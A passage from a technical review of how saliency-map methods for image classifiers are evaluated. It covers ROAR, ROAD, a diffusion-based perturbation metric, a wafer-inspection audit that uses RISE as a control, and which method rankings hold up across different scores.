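Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data in which they knew which inputs were informative. When they used a deliberately bad ranking that put the useless inputs first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and removal began to reach the informative ones. ROAR therefore correctly scored the ranking as bad.

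The test takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, or 120 runs in total. It therefore used the tiny images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet.

ROAR also has trouble with redundant evidence. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. If a map marks one of the cat's ears and ROAR removes it, the new classifier can learn to use the other.

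A more basic problem is that ROAR tests what a new classifier can learn, not what the original one used. In the dataset of white bears on snow and brown bears on grass, a faithful map of the classifier that uses only the ground would mark the ground. ROAR would blank out the ground, but the new classifier would learn to recognise the bears, so accuracy wouldn't fall. A map that wrongly marked the bear as well as the ground would get a much better score.

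ROAR results for the methods in this family are rare. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) included extremal perturbations in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. With three other methods, including integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph), the retrained classifiers lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did far better than those three and slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method, although InputIBA matched them once its maps were smoothed.

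Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, but it can remove noise from a map, so the improvement may be partly genuine. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. RISE's maps and most learned masks are smooth by construction, while FGVis aims for single-pixel detail, so a test that rewards blur would favour RISE over FGVis whichever was more faithful. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) concludes that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of perturbation method.

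### The shape of the hole gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. In a task where the class is "left" or "right", depending on where an object stands, a good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a blank patch. The new classifier can still predict the class from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

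They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape, and the third cancels it to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. A constant fill leaves the mask visible, so the third term is close to zero and almost all of the second term remains.

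The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks from gradient-based maps, with none of the image pixels. With masks from one method, it was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share an edge with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at its corners each have a weight of 1/12. If the edge neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the corner neighbours 90, the missing pixel gets $4 \times 120/6 + 4 \times 90/12 = 110$. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves their equations together. Adding a little random noise then stops a classifier from detecting that the filled pixels are exact averages.

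Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most salient first and least salient first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most salient first and least salient first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
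| With and without retraining, most salient first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least salient first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the constant fill, the method that appeared best depended on the order of removal. For example, integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image ranked last of four related methods in one order and first in the other, but ranked first in both with the new fill.

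Retraining now made little difference, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR on the same hardware.

Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, since tests with the same bias also agree. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that ROAD also favours blurry maps. The linear fill is also likely to be less convincing in a large hole, where it smoothly blends the colours at the edges. All eight methods in the study use gradients, so it doesn't rank any of the perturbation-based methods.

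Rong and colleagues suggest that the leak also affected earlier tests with a constant fill, including RISE's deletion score. But that score uses a frozen classifier, which cannot learn that a hole on the left means "left". It can still respond to shapes it already recognizes, like the balloon, but that effect differs from the one they measured with their mask-only classifier.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff address the same problem in *Decoupling pixel flipping and occlusion strategy for consistent XAI benchmarks* (2024), which aims to separate the removal test from the choice of fill.

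### Redrawing the object as the runner-up class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion for the test and asks for a specific change in the prediction. Suppose a classifier's first choice for a photograph is "tabby cat" and its second is "lynx". The procedure is:

1. Divide the saliency map into patches of 16×16 pixels and mask the top 10%.
2. Have Stable Diffusion redraw those patches, with "lynx" as the prompt.
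3. Run the classifier again. If its first choice isn't "lynx", the map scores zero.
4. If it is, make a new map for "lynx" on the redrawn picture. The score is the share of its top patches that lie either in the redrawn area or among the top patches of the original picture's "lynx" map.
5. Repeat for larger shares, up to 50%.

Because the test requires one specific class, a map gets no credit if its patches only make the picture look like a jigsaw puzzle. The test works only if Stable Diffusion can draw the second class, so only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could be used for ResNet-50.

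The paper compares the tests by how far each separates real saliency maps from random ones. On ResNet-50, the average gap was 0.49 for the new test, 0.43 for blurring, 0.26 for deleting pixels and 0.22 for using the average colour. On a vision transformer, the new test did about as well as blurring and using the average colour.

Step 4 probably produces part of the gap by itself. If each random map is drawn afresh, on average only 19% of the new map's top 10% will fall within the two earlier sets of patches. A random map therefore loses most of its score even when the prediction changes as intended, whereas a map that always marked the centre of the picture would lose nothing. In the paper's experiments, the methods' scores were closer together without this step.

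The new test also changes the ranking on convolutional networks. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, ranks first with the older fills, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranks first in the new test. The paper suggests that removing SmoothGrad's scattered pixels disturbs the classifier wherever they are in the image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) supports this explanation. It added random maps to a removal test on VGG-16 and concluded that removing isolated pixels lowers the score by more than the loss of their information would.

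Even an inpainted fill may not prevent this. In a removal test with a simple inpainting algorithm in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the score at first fell fastest for integrated gradients, but then stopped falling. The review links this to adversarial examples and notes that occlusion didn't have the problem. A quick early fall, which the deletion score rewards heavily, is therefore not always a sign of a truer map.

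In a study of whether people agreed with the 2025 metric, 22 participants saw photographs for which it and an older metric ranked different maps highest. They were asked which map best fitted the picture and the prediction, and their 656 answers overwhelmingly matched the new metric's ranking. This shows that the maps it ranks highest look convincing, but the participants couldn't know what the classifier had used, so the study has the same weakness as the pointing game. The metric's experiments also didn't include RISE, learned masks or FIDO.

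### An audit with RISE as the control

A test from May 2026 does include RISE. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* examined four classifiers that sort semiconductor wafer maps by defect pattern, each with an explanation method suited to its design. For ViT-Tiny this was attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. For the other three it was Grad-CAM. The audit then applied RISE to all four, with 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid, to see whether differences between the classifiers' scores came from the classifiers or from the explanation methods.

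| Classifier | Deletion, own method (low is good) | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, own method (high is good) | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.823 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |

RISE performs best in every case, and the large differences between the classifiers almost disappear. The paper concludes that most of those differences came from the explanation methods.

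RISE's lead is less conclusive because RISE masks with zeros, the deletion test also sets removed pixels to zero, and this version of the insertion test starts from an all-zero picture. The authors argue that zero means "no wafer here" in these maps, so it is a more natural way of removing something than grey is in a photograph. But when they repeated the deletion test with a blur, the ranking of the classifiers' own methods changed. ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third, with a score of 0.693, and ResNet18 rose from third to first, with 0.559. They didn't rescore RISE with the blur, so it is unclear how much of its lead depends on the shared fill.

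The audit also covered MVTec AD, the photographs of manufactured parts, where a classifier only has to tell good parts from defective ones. People have outlined the defects, so the audit could measure how well each map overlapped with them.

| Classifier | Deletion, own method (low is good) | Deletion, RISE | Overlap with defect, own method (high is good) | Overlap with defect, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
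| ResNet18 with attention | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

For every classifier, the method with the better deletion score has the worse overlap score. RISE now has the worse deletion score for three of the four classifiers, although it still uses the same fill as the test.

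The fill may explain this too. A deletion score of 0.938 means that DenseNet121's confidence in its prediction averaged about 94% as the image was progressively deleted. All 200 test photographs showed defective parts, and a part with blank patches may well look defective. If so, deleting the real defect doesn't lower the confidence much, because the patches look like new defects. The MVTec results also come from a single training run per classifier, and the authors present them as exploratory.

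### Planting the answer

One can avoid these difficulties by designing an experiment whose correct answer is known in advance. The D-RISE team did this with the blue dots on fire hydrants. Wagner and colleagues ran a similar test when they searched for classes that weren't in the photograph, since the correct mask was empty.

Both experiments checked a particular method, so they don't rank RISE, learned masks and generated fills against each other. A fair ranking would need clues of different kinds, because one small dot suits some methods better than others. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), which concerns methods that edit a picture to change the model's prediction, uses a dataset whose misleading clue covers many pixels to expose methods biased towards small changes. Such a test would also be useful for learned masks, whose area penalty favours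 small regions, and for RISE, which has trouble when many parts of an object can replace each other.

### Which rankings survive a change of score?

Until such tests exist, the best available check is whether a method still outperforms the others under a different score. The table applies this check to comparisons that have more than one score.

| Comparison | Where the first method does better | Where it doesn't |
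|---|---|---|
| I-GOS and Meaningful Perturbation | Deletion and insertion at all five mask sizes; pointing game with VGG16 | No reversal on these scores |
| Sliding occlusion with an inpainter and with grey | Localisation; deletion, even with a grey fill; saliency metric | Consistency of the pixel ranking across patch sizes |
| FIDO with the CA inpainter and with other fills | Saliency metric; removal test with the CA inpainter | Localisation, where it comes last |
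| HSIC and RISE | Deletion, with far fewer runs | Insertion, on all four networks |
| RISE and Grad-CAM | Deletion and insertion on ImageNet and wafer maps | Deletion on MVTec AD; most pointing-game results |

The two most stable results compare versions of the same basic method that differ only in the search or the fill. I-GOS and Meaningful Perturbation both produce smooth masks with a blur fill, so a test that favours blurry maps or a particular fill should affect them about equally. RISE and Grad-CAM differ in their fill, their resolution and the way they use the network, and any of these differences can determine which scores better on a given metric.
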